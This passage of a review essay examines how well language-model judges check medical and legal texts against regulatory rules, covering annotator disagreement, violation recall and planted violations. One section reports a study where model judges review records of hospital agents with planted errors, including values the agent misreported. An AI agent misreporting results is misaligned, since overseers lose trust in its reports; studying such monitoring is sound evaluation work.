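Supporters can reply that extraction works well when the facts are explicit. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes Cosmic, a system that checks whether web forms obtain valid consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A language model finds the forms that need consent, a parser turns each form into logical facts, and rules written with privacy experts produce the verdict. Cosmic detected 99.1% of the violations in its evaluation. Many of the facts it uses are visible in the form, such as whether a box is already ticked. A person's distress or the seriousness of a risk is much harder to extract.

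A person can also review uncertain facts, but only if there aren't too many of them. In Lyu and colleagues' confirmatory test, 431 of the 500 conversations had at least one undetermined fact and would have gone to human review under this approach.

Coding rules also takes a lot of work. Stadler and colleagues note that an earlier rule-based scorer for the same student summaries needed separate dictionaries for each language and more manual work for every new patient case. Language models can now write much of the code. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns each legal provision into two coded conditions, one for when it applies and one for what counts as compliance. A second model call scores the code and prompts corrections. In tests on three privacy and AI laws, the system's F1 was 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than competing methods'.

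In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, an agency had outsourced facial images in June 2020 but disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model judged the disclosure sufficient, while the coded version checked its date as a separate condition and found a violation. They acknowledge that translating law into formal rules remains prone to error, so someone who knows the law should review the code. For a consent-form rule set, this review would need repeating only when the rules change. The coded layer adds ten seconds per item, which matters less for a consent form than for a live chatbot.

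Neither answer helps much with rules about how a reader will understand the text. Code can measure sentence length, but short sentences can still play down a risk. In Lyu and colleagues' system, literal tests can give the wrong verdict. A reply that gives a British user the right local crisis line violates the crisis rule because it contains neither 988 nor 911. A reply that warns "1,200 calories is too low" in a conversation about disordered eating counts as giving a numeric target. The extractor could answer a question such as "Does the reply encourage the behaviour?", but it would then be doing the same work as a judge model.

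### Which rules suit each method

The best method depends on the evidence that a rule requires, and one consent form needs several:

| Kind of rule | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The ClinicalTrials.gov notice | Code searches the text |
| A stated fact | The expected duration | A model extracts the fact and code tests it |
| A requirement with a clear condition | Compensation for injury, if the protocol classifies the study as more than minimal risk | A model extracts the condition and the statement, and code combines them |
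| Meaning or emphasis | Whether the form understates a risk | A judge, with human review |

The code can also run before the model. In *Who labels best?*, a program that used text patterns to label CT reports on blood clots in the lung had an F1 of 0.81. Sending only its failures to a language model raised the median F1 to 0.99. To get that gain in practice, the system has to recognise when the patterns have failed.

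Many requirements must be split into parts before anyone can choose a method for checking them. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement.

Rhodes found that language models do this sorting poorly. Four models agreed almost perfectly with one another on clear examples, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance. Rhodes used model-assigned labels as the reference for most of the regulatory text, so the models' error rates are uncertain, but their disagreement with one another doesn't depend on those labels.

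Rhodes is mainly concerned with AI agents that face thousands of rules, but a regulatory specialist could sort InformGen's 18 rules by hand into those that code can check and those that need judgement. The more dangerous mistake would be to give code a rule that needs judgement. For example, code that only checks whether the Risks section names a risk would pass the cancer trial's form because it mentions nausea, even though it leaves out liver damage.

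## Whether human labels are a sound standard

Almost every measure so far treats the annotators' labels as correct. If the text omits a risk and both the annotator and the judge miss the omission, the result counts as agreement, while an omission that only the judge notices counts as a false alarm. Agreement therefore can't show that a judge is right unless the annotators are right, and experts often read the same rule differently.

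Disagreement among annotators weakens the case for replacing them, which relies on agreement as its main evidence. It can also explain why a judge falls short of full agreement, because no judge can match several people who disagree with one another. If the judge only sorts text for human review, the final decision may depend on which reviewer reads the form. Coded rules apply the same interpretation every time, but someone still has to choose it.

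### Legal specialists and the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter et al., 2026) compared ten language models with people who have legal training. The task was to check compliance with a specific law, the EU AI Act, though the texts were not medical. The Act requires companies to assess high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market, and the models judged documents like those a company would prepare for this assessment.

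Real documents of this kind are rarely public, so GPT-4.1-mini wrote 120 excerpts about fictional systems, with uses ranging from credit scoring to emergency dispatch. It first invented a system, then devised subtle ways for the system to break one of five articles of the Act, then wrote documentation that presented the facts without commenting on the law. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance. The articles cover risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

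The reference labels came from six annotators: two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student. All six listed regulation among their specialisms and attended a training session on the Act. Three annotators scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), taking about 20 minutes per excerpt.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators who leaned in opposite directions, one by −0.92 points and the other by +0.60. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786. The researchers kept everyone's labels to avoid dropping people after seeing the results.

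Annotators disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The reference label is the median, 5, so a judge that answers 5 gets full credit. If the annotator who gave the 1 found a real violation, that label is wrong, but the error would not appear in the agreement figures.

Annotators who agree on the facts can also differ on how the law applies. One excerpt describes a traffic-safety system trained mostly on data from wealthy central districts, which underestimates hazards elsewhere. All three annotators noticed the gap in the data, but they scored data governance 2, 3 and 3. The one who gave a 2 chose it rather than a 1 because the article has "few brightline requirements". Another gave a 3 because the company had tried to correct the problem but didn't describe the effect.

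The models received the same documents and articles as the annotators, with very similar instructions. The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives the result of a separate test that compares each model with individual annotators on half of the excerpts.

| Model | Weighted kappa with the median label | Average error in points | Annotators the model beat, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
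| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its 0.863 isn't comparable with the annotators' 0.651, so the gap doesn't show that it outperforms them. Only the first figure benefits from pooling the annotators' scores, and the two statistics treat disagreement differently.

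### Leaving out one annotator

The last column of the table comes from a fairer comparison, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one annotator and asks whether the model's labels are closer to the remaining annotators' labels than the left-out person's are. It computes two shares:

```
model's share     = items where the model is at least as close
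                    to the remaining annotators as the person is
annotator's share = items where the person is at least as close
                    to them as the model is

The model wins if a significance test shows that
annotator's share − model's share < allowance
```

A tie counts for both the model and the annotator. Because a model is cheaper than a person, the allowance lets it win even if it is slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.2, for example, a model with a share of 75% could beat an annotator with a share of 85%, given enough items. The researchers repeat the comparison, leaving out each annotator in turn. If the model beats at least half of them, the test counts replacement as justified.

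Three of the ten models passed the test on *AIReg-Bench*, and the other seven did not beat any annotator. This is decent evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels are in line with those of this group of annotators. But the test used only 60 excerpts and three annotators, so each comparison had only two people as its standard. An annotator with a strong leaning is also easier to beat than a typical one.

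The original test needs the same annotators to label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human panel. In trials with 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

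The models in *AIReg-Bench* date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well come closer to the median label. But the annotators' disagreement with one another would remain, so a higher score would not show whether the median is the right reading of the Act.

### Doctors who disagree with one another

In medical studies, agreement between human raters varies greatly with the question they are asked. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), language models answered questions about eye problems that people had posted under YouTube videos. Two other models judged the answers, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident independently rated 640 of these answers. The table gives the unweighted kappas.

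| Quality rated | Senior and resident | Judge and senior | Judge and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.664 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
| Empathy | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.736 |
| Completeness | 0.572 | 0.436 | 0.471 |

On accuracy, the judge agreed with each doctor better than the doctors agreed with each other. This might suggest that the judge is more reliable than either doctor, but the raw agreement points to a simpler explanation. The doctors disagreed on 16.2% of the answers. The judge disagreed with the senior on 10.5% and with the resident on 12.5%. An answer could only be accurate or inaccurate, so whenever the doctors disagreed, the judge had to side with one of them. The share of answers on which it contradicted both is therefore

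(10.5% + 12.5% − 16.2%) ÷ 2 = 3.4%

The judge therefore agreed with the senior on about 56% of the disputed answers and with the resident on 44%. A coin toss on those answers would have produced nearly the same kappas. The judge did well where the doctors agreed, but its high kappas are not evidence that it chose correctly where they disagreed.

The judge also worked from reference answers written by the senior ophthalmologist, so its verdicts weren't independent of one of the two people it was tested against. The researchers deliberately included many answers that the judge had rated inaccurate, so the kappas don't measure agreement on an ordinary batch of answers.

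Completeness is the criterion closest to a compliance check, because both involve looking for missing content. The doctors agreed with each other about completeness more than they agreed with the judge. Bulla and colleagues suspect that the raters differed over which parts of a comment were questions that needed an answer. A more precise instruction might have reduced that disagreement.

Experts agreed far less in the 2025 study *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* by Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, in which GPT-4 matched at least one expert on 83% of items. Four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries and chose the better summary in each pair or declared a tie. All four agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs, and the average pairwise kappa between experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across five datasets.

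Chen and colleagues also left out one expert at a time and compared that person with the majority of the other three. The left-out experts matched the majority on an average of 45.1% of pairs, and GPT-4 matched it on 47.0%. (The paper also gives 47.4% for the experts, but their four individual results average 45.1%.) GPT-4 was about as good as an expert by this measure, but random guessing among three options would score about 33%, and the experts agreed so little that matching them is weak evidence of good judgment.

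Choosing the better of two summaries is more subjective than checking a written rule. The two reviewers who checked trial reports against the CONSORT list agreed completely on some explicit items. The low agreement among Chen's experts is therefore a concern mainly for rules about emphasis or clarity, such as whether a consent form understates a risk.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when a model and a clinician reach the same verdict, they may have found different faults. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three language models judge whether answers to patients' questions leave out important information. When a model and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. They partly agreed in 45.2% and named entirely different omissions in 30.2%.

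One answer concerned weightlifting during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe. Both omissions may be real, but an editor who fixed only what the judge reported would miss the clinician's concern.

The measure was generous in one respect, because a judge got full credit for naming the clinician's concern even if it also listed several others. But GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also compared the reasons, using examples that two of the researchers had labelled. The percentages depend on how well it did this, and they combine its results as a judge with those of two weaker models.

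The verdicts were also poor. DeLucia and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one; guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 49% to 66%, excluding one set-up whose reference labels came from nearly the same procedure as the judge's. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so using the judge to sort them would have saved almost no work.

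The clinicians' standard, however, depended partly on a language model. In HealthBench, one of the two datasets, clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer met them. GPT-4.1's errors in applying the criteria could therefore appear in the results as clinicians' verdicts.

The difference in reasons matters more in regulatory work than in a general quality score. Suppose a judge and an annotator both mark the Risks section of the cancer trial's consent form as "violated". The judge's reason is that the section doesn't mention pain after the biopsy, and the annotator's is that it doesn't mention liver damage. This is recorded as agreement in the confusion matrix. If the hospital responds to the judge's label by adding a sentence about pain, the form still omits liver damage, the most serious risk.

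A sponsor that has to defend its review to the FDA also needs to show which requirement applied and which part of the text met or broke it, so a matching verdict with the wrong reason does not help. In the 1,000-check example, the judge correctly flagged 30 violations. If its reasons matched the annotators' at the rates DeLucia and colleagues found, they would fully capture the annotators' concern for only about seven of those violations and miss it entirely for nine.

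Compliance checks with narrow rules should do better than this. If a rule requires a form to state the expected duration, only one thing can be missing. For broader rules, researchers could have annotators record the omission as well as the label, and count a flag as correct only if the judge names the same omission.

### Who the annotators are

A high kappa between annotators doesn't show that they are experts. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 pairs of requirements from the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA. Each pair has one of three labels: the agencies agree, they diverge, or only one of them addresses the matter. For example, the FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up for gene therapies, while the EMA decides the length case by case.

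Two of the paper's authors labelled the pairs. One is a solution architect for a regulatory-document AI platform and the other a product manager for a clinical-trial AI platform, and neither has formal credentials in regulatory affairs. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.85, was well above the legal annotators' alpha of 0.651, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. Wu and colleagues call the benchmark "expert-grounded" because 59 of the pairs come from published comparisons in which specialists matched the requirements by topic. The two authors, not the specialists, assigned the labels.

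The two annotators also worked from different instructions. One applied the definitions of the labels, and the other asked what each requirement would oblige a drug company to do. Their agreement suggests that the labels don't depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. However, both annotators could still have misunderstood the same thing, such as a technical term that a regulatory specialist would read differently.

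The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which pairs involved a silent agency, with a kappa of 0.98. But Wu and colleagues have only moderate confidence in each of those 21 labels, because a search of an agency's guidance can miss a passage. If it does, two people who rely on the same search will make the same mistake.

The annotators disagreed on ten pairs. The wording of the source papers settled six, and the other four kept the first annotator's label. Four labels hardly affect the overall score, but a judge that agreed with the second annotator on those pairs would be marked wrong for no good reason.

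### Is the human level good enough?

Supporters of replacement can accept all this and still argue that a judge only needs to match people. If a hospital would trust any one of three annotators to check a form, and the judge agrees with the group as well as each annotator does, the hospital seems to lose nothing by using the judge. This is a fair argument against demanding perfect agreement. It works best when the annotators agree well, have the right expertise and make independent errors.

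Shared errors are harder to deal with because agreement with the annotators doesn't reveal them. Suppose the annotators in the 1,000-check example found 50 violations but overlooked another 20, perhaps because none of them consulted the trial protocol. A judge that also lacks the protocol will probably overlook them too. Its violation recall would appear to be 60% (30 of 50), but would actually be 43% (30 of 70). If a better judge flagged ten of the overlooked violations, they would be counted as false alarms.

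Comparing a model judge with a second model may not reveal its errors. On *AIReg-Bench*, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92 with each other but 0.78 and 0.73, respectively, with the annotators' median. Both tended to score more leniently than the annotators, so they agreed partly because they made the same mistake.

Systematic bias also matters more in a model judge than in a person. The strict and lenient annotators in *AIReg-Bench* partly balanced each other, and a hospital with several reviewers gets some of the same protection. If one model replaces them all, its bias affects every form. In the three datasets where Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with both experts and non-experts, it agreed with the experts on 51% of pairs and with two people without medical training on 64%. When GPT-4 and the non-experts preferred a different summary from the experts, it was often for fluency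 or surface detail, while the experts prioritised clinical accuracy. A judge with this preference would favour a well-written consent form that leaves something out, and an overall agreement score at the human level could hide the preference.

### Finding a better standard

Researchers can improve the labels by having annotators discuss their disagreements and a specialist settle those that remain. For the excerpt with scores of 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5, which hides the low score, whereas a discussion would bring up the violation one annotator thought they had found. The specialist should decide before seeing the judge's verdict and record the reason for each decision. Adjudication can't correct errors that everyone shares, and it may turn one person's reading into the standard, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' study, where a senior clinician settled the mental-health rules.

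Researchers could also keep all the labels and report violation recall separately for violations that every annotator found and those that only some found. Missing a unanimous violation is a much clearer failure than missing a disputed one. Disputed checks are also good candidates for human review. But a hospital has to approve the form or send it back, so someone must eventually make a single decision from the differing labels.

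It is often better to clarify the rule before arguing about the labels. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) contains 110 questions about the EU AI Act, each with up to five short criteria for a correct answer. In preliminary tests, the judge's verdicts were closer to the question author's when it applied these criteria than when it compared answers with a reference answer in prose. The authors could see how GPT-5.4 scored trial answers while they edited the criteria, so part of the improvement may come from wording that suited that model. A more precise rule can also depart from the law. If a team replaces "reasonably foreseeable risks" with a fixed list of side effects, annotators will agree more easily, even if the list omits a risk that the regulation covers.

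A regulator's decisions are more authoritative than the labels of any panel of annotators. Few such decisions existed for the AI Act when Marino and colleagues wrote their paper, because courts had not yet interpreted it and the technical standards were unfinished. Consent forms have a longer record, and some of the warning letters that the FDA publishes about clinical trials cite faulty consent. These letters cover violations that the agency chose to pursue, so researchers can use them to test whether a model catches known violations but not how often it wrongly flags compliant forms. An individual official's opinion is weaker evidence than an agency decision, since FDA assessors in the *FDARxBench* study sometimes disagreed.

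For consent forms, the most practical approach is probably to have regulatory specialists clarify the rules, then have at least two of them independently label each form and record what it is missing. A third can resolve disagreements. Violations from published FDA letters can provide a separate test for errors that the whole panel might share.

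## Whether judges catch the violations that annotators find

Good labels don't help if the judge matches them only on compliant text. *NTCIR-18 MedNLP-CHAT Determining Medical, Ethical and Legal Risks in Patient-Doctor Conversations*, by Aramaki, Wakamiya and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition that tested this on legal rules. Nine teams built systems to decide whether a chatbot's answer to a patient posed a medical, ethical or legal risk, first under Japanese norms and then under German ones.

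For the Japanese part, specialists labelled real chatbot answers and gave a reason for each risk they found. One patient with a poor appetite and stomach pain when hungry asked whether to worry about stomach cancer. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor soon and added that gastritis, a duodenal ulcer or irritable bowel syndrome could also be the cause. The expert labelled this a legal risk because the answer named possible diseases from symptoms, which comes close to a diagnosis. Many readers would find the answer helpful, and a judge that hasn't been given the expert's strict reading of the law would probably pass it.

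In the German part, physicians wrote correct answers to questions about kidney disease, with some help from ChatGPT, and the researchers then altered a random 60% of them to break German medical, ethical or legal guidelines. The labels therefore don't depend on an annotator noticing the violation, but deliberate violations may differ from the ones chatbots produce.

### GPT-4o on legal risk

As a baseline, the organisers asked GPT-4o to identify the risks in each answer, first without examples and then with up to ten labelled ones. The Japanese test set had 126 answers, of which 18 posed legal risks. The counts in this table were calculated from the organisers' published accuracy, precision and recall.

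| Judge | Language of the text | Violations caught, of 18 | Safe answers flagged, of 108 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every answer | Any | 0 | 0 | 86% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Japanese | 1 | 18 | 72% | 0.446 |
| GPT-4o, 3 examples | Japanese | 1 | 9 | 79% | 0.478 |
| GPT-4o, 5 examples | Japanese | 13 | 28 | 74% | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | Japanese | 9 | 23 | 75% | 0.601 |
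| GPT-4o, 10 examples | English | 14 | 30 | 73% | 0.636 |

Without examples, GPT-4o did worse than a judge that passes everything, on both accuracy and macro F1. Its accuracy was highest with three examples, but it caught only one violation in that setting. With five examples it caught 13, perhaps because one of the two added examples showed what the experts meant by a legal risk.

The best system submitted for the Japanese text had a macro F1 of 0.741. It was a BERT classifier, a much smaller kind of language model. Its developers trained it on the labelled answers and used a larger model only to generate extra training text.

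This task is harder than a normal compliance check because the organisers' prompts for GPT-4o contained no legal rule, so the model had to infer from a few examples how Japanese experts read the law. Supplying the rule would probably have helped, though by how much is uncertain. In *AusClinBench* (2026), every model answered the health-advertising question correctly once given the clause. However, the answer included the maximum fine, which the clause states, so some of that gain came from copying a number.

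GPT-4o missed most of the legal violations in the German answers. With ten examples, its published recall was 0.633, but this is a macro average of its recall on answers with violations and on answers without them. The published rates fit 33 violations among 112 answers, with GPT-4o catching 10 of the 33 (30%) and wrongly flagging three of the other 79 answers. Without examples, it caught seven violations.

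GerMedBERT, a small German medical model that the organisers trained on the task, scores 0.513 in the same column of results. That score fits plain violation recall, so the column seems to mix two measures. GPT-4o scores much higher in the column, although GerMedBERT caught about half of the violations and GPT-4o fewer than a third. This comparison is rough because GerMedBERT's figures are consistent with a test set of 119 answers instead of 112. Aramaki and colleagues point out that all their baseline models missed many legal risks.

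### A judge in three stages

Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues, in *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* (2026), tried to do better on the same 126 Japanese answers, in English translation. Four of the five researchers had also helped to organise the competition. Their system runs GPT-4o several times on each answer:

1. A general assessor decides whether the answer poses each of the three risks.
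2. Three specialist prompts, one each for medicine, ethics and law, reassess the answer. Each receives passages from a collection of 148 documents, including Japanese laws, health ministry guidance and Wikipedia articles.
3. A final assessor reads both sets of labels and the specialists' reasons, then decides.

The system's macro F1 averaged 0.800 across the three risks, and it got all three labels right for 76 of the 126 answers. Its macro F1 for legal risk was 0.821. The paper reports this as a gain of 0.096 over the best competition system, but that is relative to the best system on the English text. The best system on the Japanese text scored 0.741, which makes the gain 0.080.

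The paper's recall figures are also macro averages. The next table is reconstructed from the errors and averages the paper reports, not copied from its confusion matrices.

| Risk | Violations caught | Safe answers flagged | Violation recall | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 11 of 18 | 3 of 108 | 61% | 0.792 |
| Medical | 47 of 51 | 37 of 75 | 92% | 0.714 |
| Ethical | 7 of 8 | 2 of 118 | 88% | 0.929 |

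The system missed 7 of the 18 legal violations and only 4 of the 51 medical ones, even though its reported recall is higher for legal risk than for medical risk. False alarms lowered the medical figure to 0.714, since the system flagged about half of the medically safe answers. Tamayo and colleagues instead interpret that figure as a sign that the system passed unsafe answers.

The 61% recall is based on only 18 legal violations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 80%. The researchers left GPT-4o's randomness setting at 1 and did not test repeated runs, so another run might catch a few more or fewer violations.

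The three-stage system has a higher macro F1 than the plain prompt with ten examples (0.821 against 0.636), but it isn't necessarily the better judge for sorting text. On the same English answers, the plain prompt caught 14 legal violations and raised 30 false alarms. The three-stage system caught three fewer violations but raised 27 fewer false alarms. A hospital that considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer the plain prompt.

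Tamayo and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Legal macro F1 | All three labels right, of 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.821 | 76 |
| Three stages, no specialists or documents | 0.843 | 79 |
| Specialists but no documents | 0.511 | 37 |
| Documents but no specialists | 0.719 | 76 |
| No second stage | 0.513 | 39 |

Checking each answer a second time produced most of the improvement. The specialists and documents did not improve the detection of legal risk, where the version without either caught 12 violations with the same three false alarms. A version that could search only Wikipedia scored 0.857, slightly above the one that could also search Japanese law. When the researchers replaced the Japanese documents with American and European ones, the number of answers with all three labels right fell only from 76 to 72.

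The text of the law seems to have contributed little. The search may have returned the wrong provisions, but the researchers kept no record of what it retrieved. The final assessor also never saw the documents themselves.

Some of the judge's apparent errors on medical answers may not be its own. A nurse rated the potential harm of five answers that several versions of the judge had misclassified. The nurse rated the harm as minimal and minor for the two risky answers that the judge had passed, but as moderate for one that the judge had flagged and the experts had labelled safe. That answer suggested that medication or exercise could cure rheumatism. Flagging it was arguably more useful than catching the two missed violations would have been.

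### How a total can hide a failing rule

Each of the three risk labels covers many possible violations, but a checklist can show how a judge does on single requirements. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check 110 health-economics papers against 26 items of the CHEERS reporting checklist, for a total of 2,860 checks. Like CONSORT, CHEERS is a publishing standard, not a law.

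The reviewers were informatics students and faculty, not regulatory specialists. Two of them independently rated each verdict, along with the explanation and quotation GPT-4o gave for it. This is a weaker test than labelling the papers without seeing GPT-4o's answers, since a persuasive explanation could sway a reviewer.

Dun and colleagues didn't settle disagreements between reviewers. They calculated every result twice, once from the lower of the two ratings and once from the higher. In effect, a verdict counts as right in the first calculation only if both reviewers accepted it, and in the second if at least one did. Combining the two published matrices shows how often the reviewers split:

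| | Judge: item reported | Judge: item missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accepted the verdict | 1,682 | 537 |
| One reviewer accepted it | 79 | 410 |
| Neither accepted it | 8 | 144 |
| Total | 1,769 | 1,091 |

The reviewers disagreed with each other about 38% of the judge's flags but only 4% of its passes. Between 49% and 87% of the flags were correct, depending on whether the disputed ones are counted as correct.

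In this study, "positive" means that the paper reports the item, so the published sensitivity of 0.752 is compliance recall and the specificity of 0.861 is violation recall. Both come from the stricter calculation, in which the judge caught 537 of 624 missing items. Under the lenient calculation, it caught 947 of 955, or 99%.

The headline agreement of "72.3% to 94.7%" also needs a correction, because the two figures count different verdicts. The lower one counts only the 2,067 verdicts rated accurate with adequate support. The upper one also includes verdicts rated accurate with inadequate support, which the study's own yes-or-no scoring treats as correct. Adding the 152 such verdicts to the lower count gives 2,219 of 2,860, or 77.6%, which matches the matrix.

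The judge's recall varied widely between items, so neither total describes the individual items well. On the item about characterising uncertainty, the judge had a compliance recall of 95% and a violation recall of 100%. On two others, which concern effects on different groups of people and the effect of involving patients in the study, compliance recall was 10% to 12%. The judge marked each of these two items as missing from nearly every paper, including most of those that reported it.

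The opposite happened with the item on background and objectives. The judge passed almost every paper, so its violation recall was zero or close to it. An author who relied on the judge would rarely if ever learn that this item was missing, even though the judge's overall recall was 86%. Wang and colleagues' recalls for InformGen's consent forms also pool several rules, so they could hide the same kind of failure.

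A report of near-zero recall should also give the number of papers in which the reviewers found the problem. If they found the background inadequate in only two papers, the judge made two mistakes, but if it missed nearly all of thirty, it is useless for that item.

### Newer models and the violations they miss

Models newer than GPT-4o do much better on some rules. The closest evidence on legal checks of medical text comes from other regulated documents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested whether privacy policies contain the disclosures that Article 13 of the GDPR requires. The best combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 90% to 94%, and every combination beat an older purpose-built classifier. Article 13's requirements resemble the basic elements of a consent form because each specifies something the text must state.

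Sadhu and colleagues used cases whose labels came from regulatory enforcement texts, about half of them violations. Four general-purpose models classified 90% to 92% of the cases correctly, so they caught at least about 80% of the violations, even if every error was a missed violation. A fifth model, Llama Guard, is a specialised safety filter that the researchers adapted to take a written rule. It labelled 98.5% of the cases compliant, so it can't have caught more than about 3% of the violations.

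In medicine, models' performance still varies sharply from rule to rule. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested whether four models detected when a treatment plan for chronic kidney disease left out a recommended drug. It used about 35 synthetic cases for each drug class.

| Omitted drug | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek R1 |
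|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Finerenone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| RAS inhibitor | 74% | 46% | 91% | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 82% of the omissions across the three rules combined, but it missed more than half of one kind.

Judges also catch some types of error more often than others. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 single errors in the records of AI agents that retrieve test results and place orders in a simulated hospital system. Six open models then judged each faulty record and its correct original separately. On average, they caught 84% of all the errors, including 99% of the swapped units but only 49% of the values the agent misreported.

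A majority vote of the six judges made this weakness worse. It caught only 35% of the misreported values because most of the judges tended to miss the same ones. In nine of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge stated that the value contradicted the record but still called the case safe. A consent form that gives the wrong trial duration contains a similar error, and a judge with the protocol in its prompt could likewise detect the mismatch but not flag it as a violation.

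Omissions in longer texts seem even harder for judges to detect. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took clinical notes of consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They measured how often a judge, which also saw the transcript, scored the flawed note below the intact version. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content and 50% to 63% of the time for omissions, where chance is 50%. DeLucia and colleagues had similarly poor results with incomplete answers to patients. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may be better than LLM judges at detecting omissions.

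Changing the wording of the prompt or letting several judges vote did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with an omission. One version of this method caught 24.6% of them and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%.

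This result is less discouraging for a rule such as "state the expected duration", which already tells the judge what to look for, but it is a serious concern for the rule on foreseeable risks. The coded version of that rule lists the protocol's risks and checks the form for each one. Fox and colleagues give good reason to expect that this would work better than a single open question but would still miss some violations.

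Breaking a rule into parts can also raise violation recall. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) tested this on images in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*. The model Gemma 4 caught 57.5% of violations when it was simply given the UK advertising code, and 69.8% when a program combined its answers to smaller questions about each image. On food safety rules, recall rose from 34.5% to 89.3%. Images are a different problem from consent forms, but these results are stronger evidence for writing rules as code than the method's repeatability is.

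### What a validation should report

A validation should give violation recall for every rule, with the counts behind it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember past conversations, reports its judge's results in roughly this way. The table shows the results for 855 cases.

| Type of violation | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Violation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
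| Confidentiality | 61 | 1 | 95 | 98% |
| Authorisation | 55 | 9 | 26 | 86% |
| Consistency | 33 | 7 | 8 | 83% |
| Appropriateness | 12 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The table shows that this judge rarely misses a breach of confidentiality but raises more false alarms than correct flags, and that the 75% in the last row comes from only 16 violations. It also makes clear which class is positive. Tamayo and colleagues' legal result would have been much easier to interpret if reported as "11 of 18 caught, 3 of 108 falsely flagged" rather than as a recall of 0.792.

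Some rules will have no violations in the sample. In *TherapyGym* (2026), which tests therapy chatbots, neither the expert annotators nor the judge found a chatbot giving medical advice in the 97 labelled items. Agreement was perfect, but the researchers reported recall as undefined because there were no violations to detect. They then planted violations in the dialogues, and the judge detected them without flagging the unaltered versions.

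Planting violations may be the only practical way to test a whole rule set. To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 90% of the violations of one rule, it has to catch 29 out of 29, since a judge with a recall of exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. InformGen's 18 rules would therefore need 522 violations. If 5% of checks were violations, annotators would have to label about 580 consent forms to find that many, and some rules would still have too few. Editing 522 passages is far less work, and pairing each with its original, as Ghafouri did, would also reveal a judge that flags everything.

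The planted violations should include subtle ones, such as a form that mentions changes in liver tests but not liver damage, because a deleted paragraph is too easy to catch. Researchers should report recall on naturally occurring violations separately, even if there are few. If recall is much lower on these than on the planted violations, the planted ones were probably too obvious.

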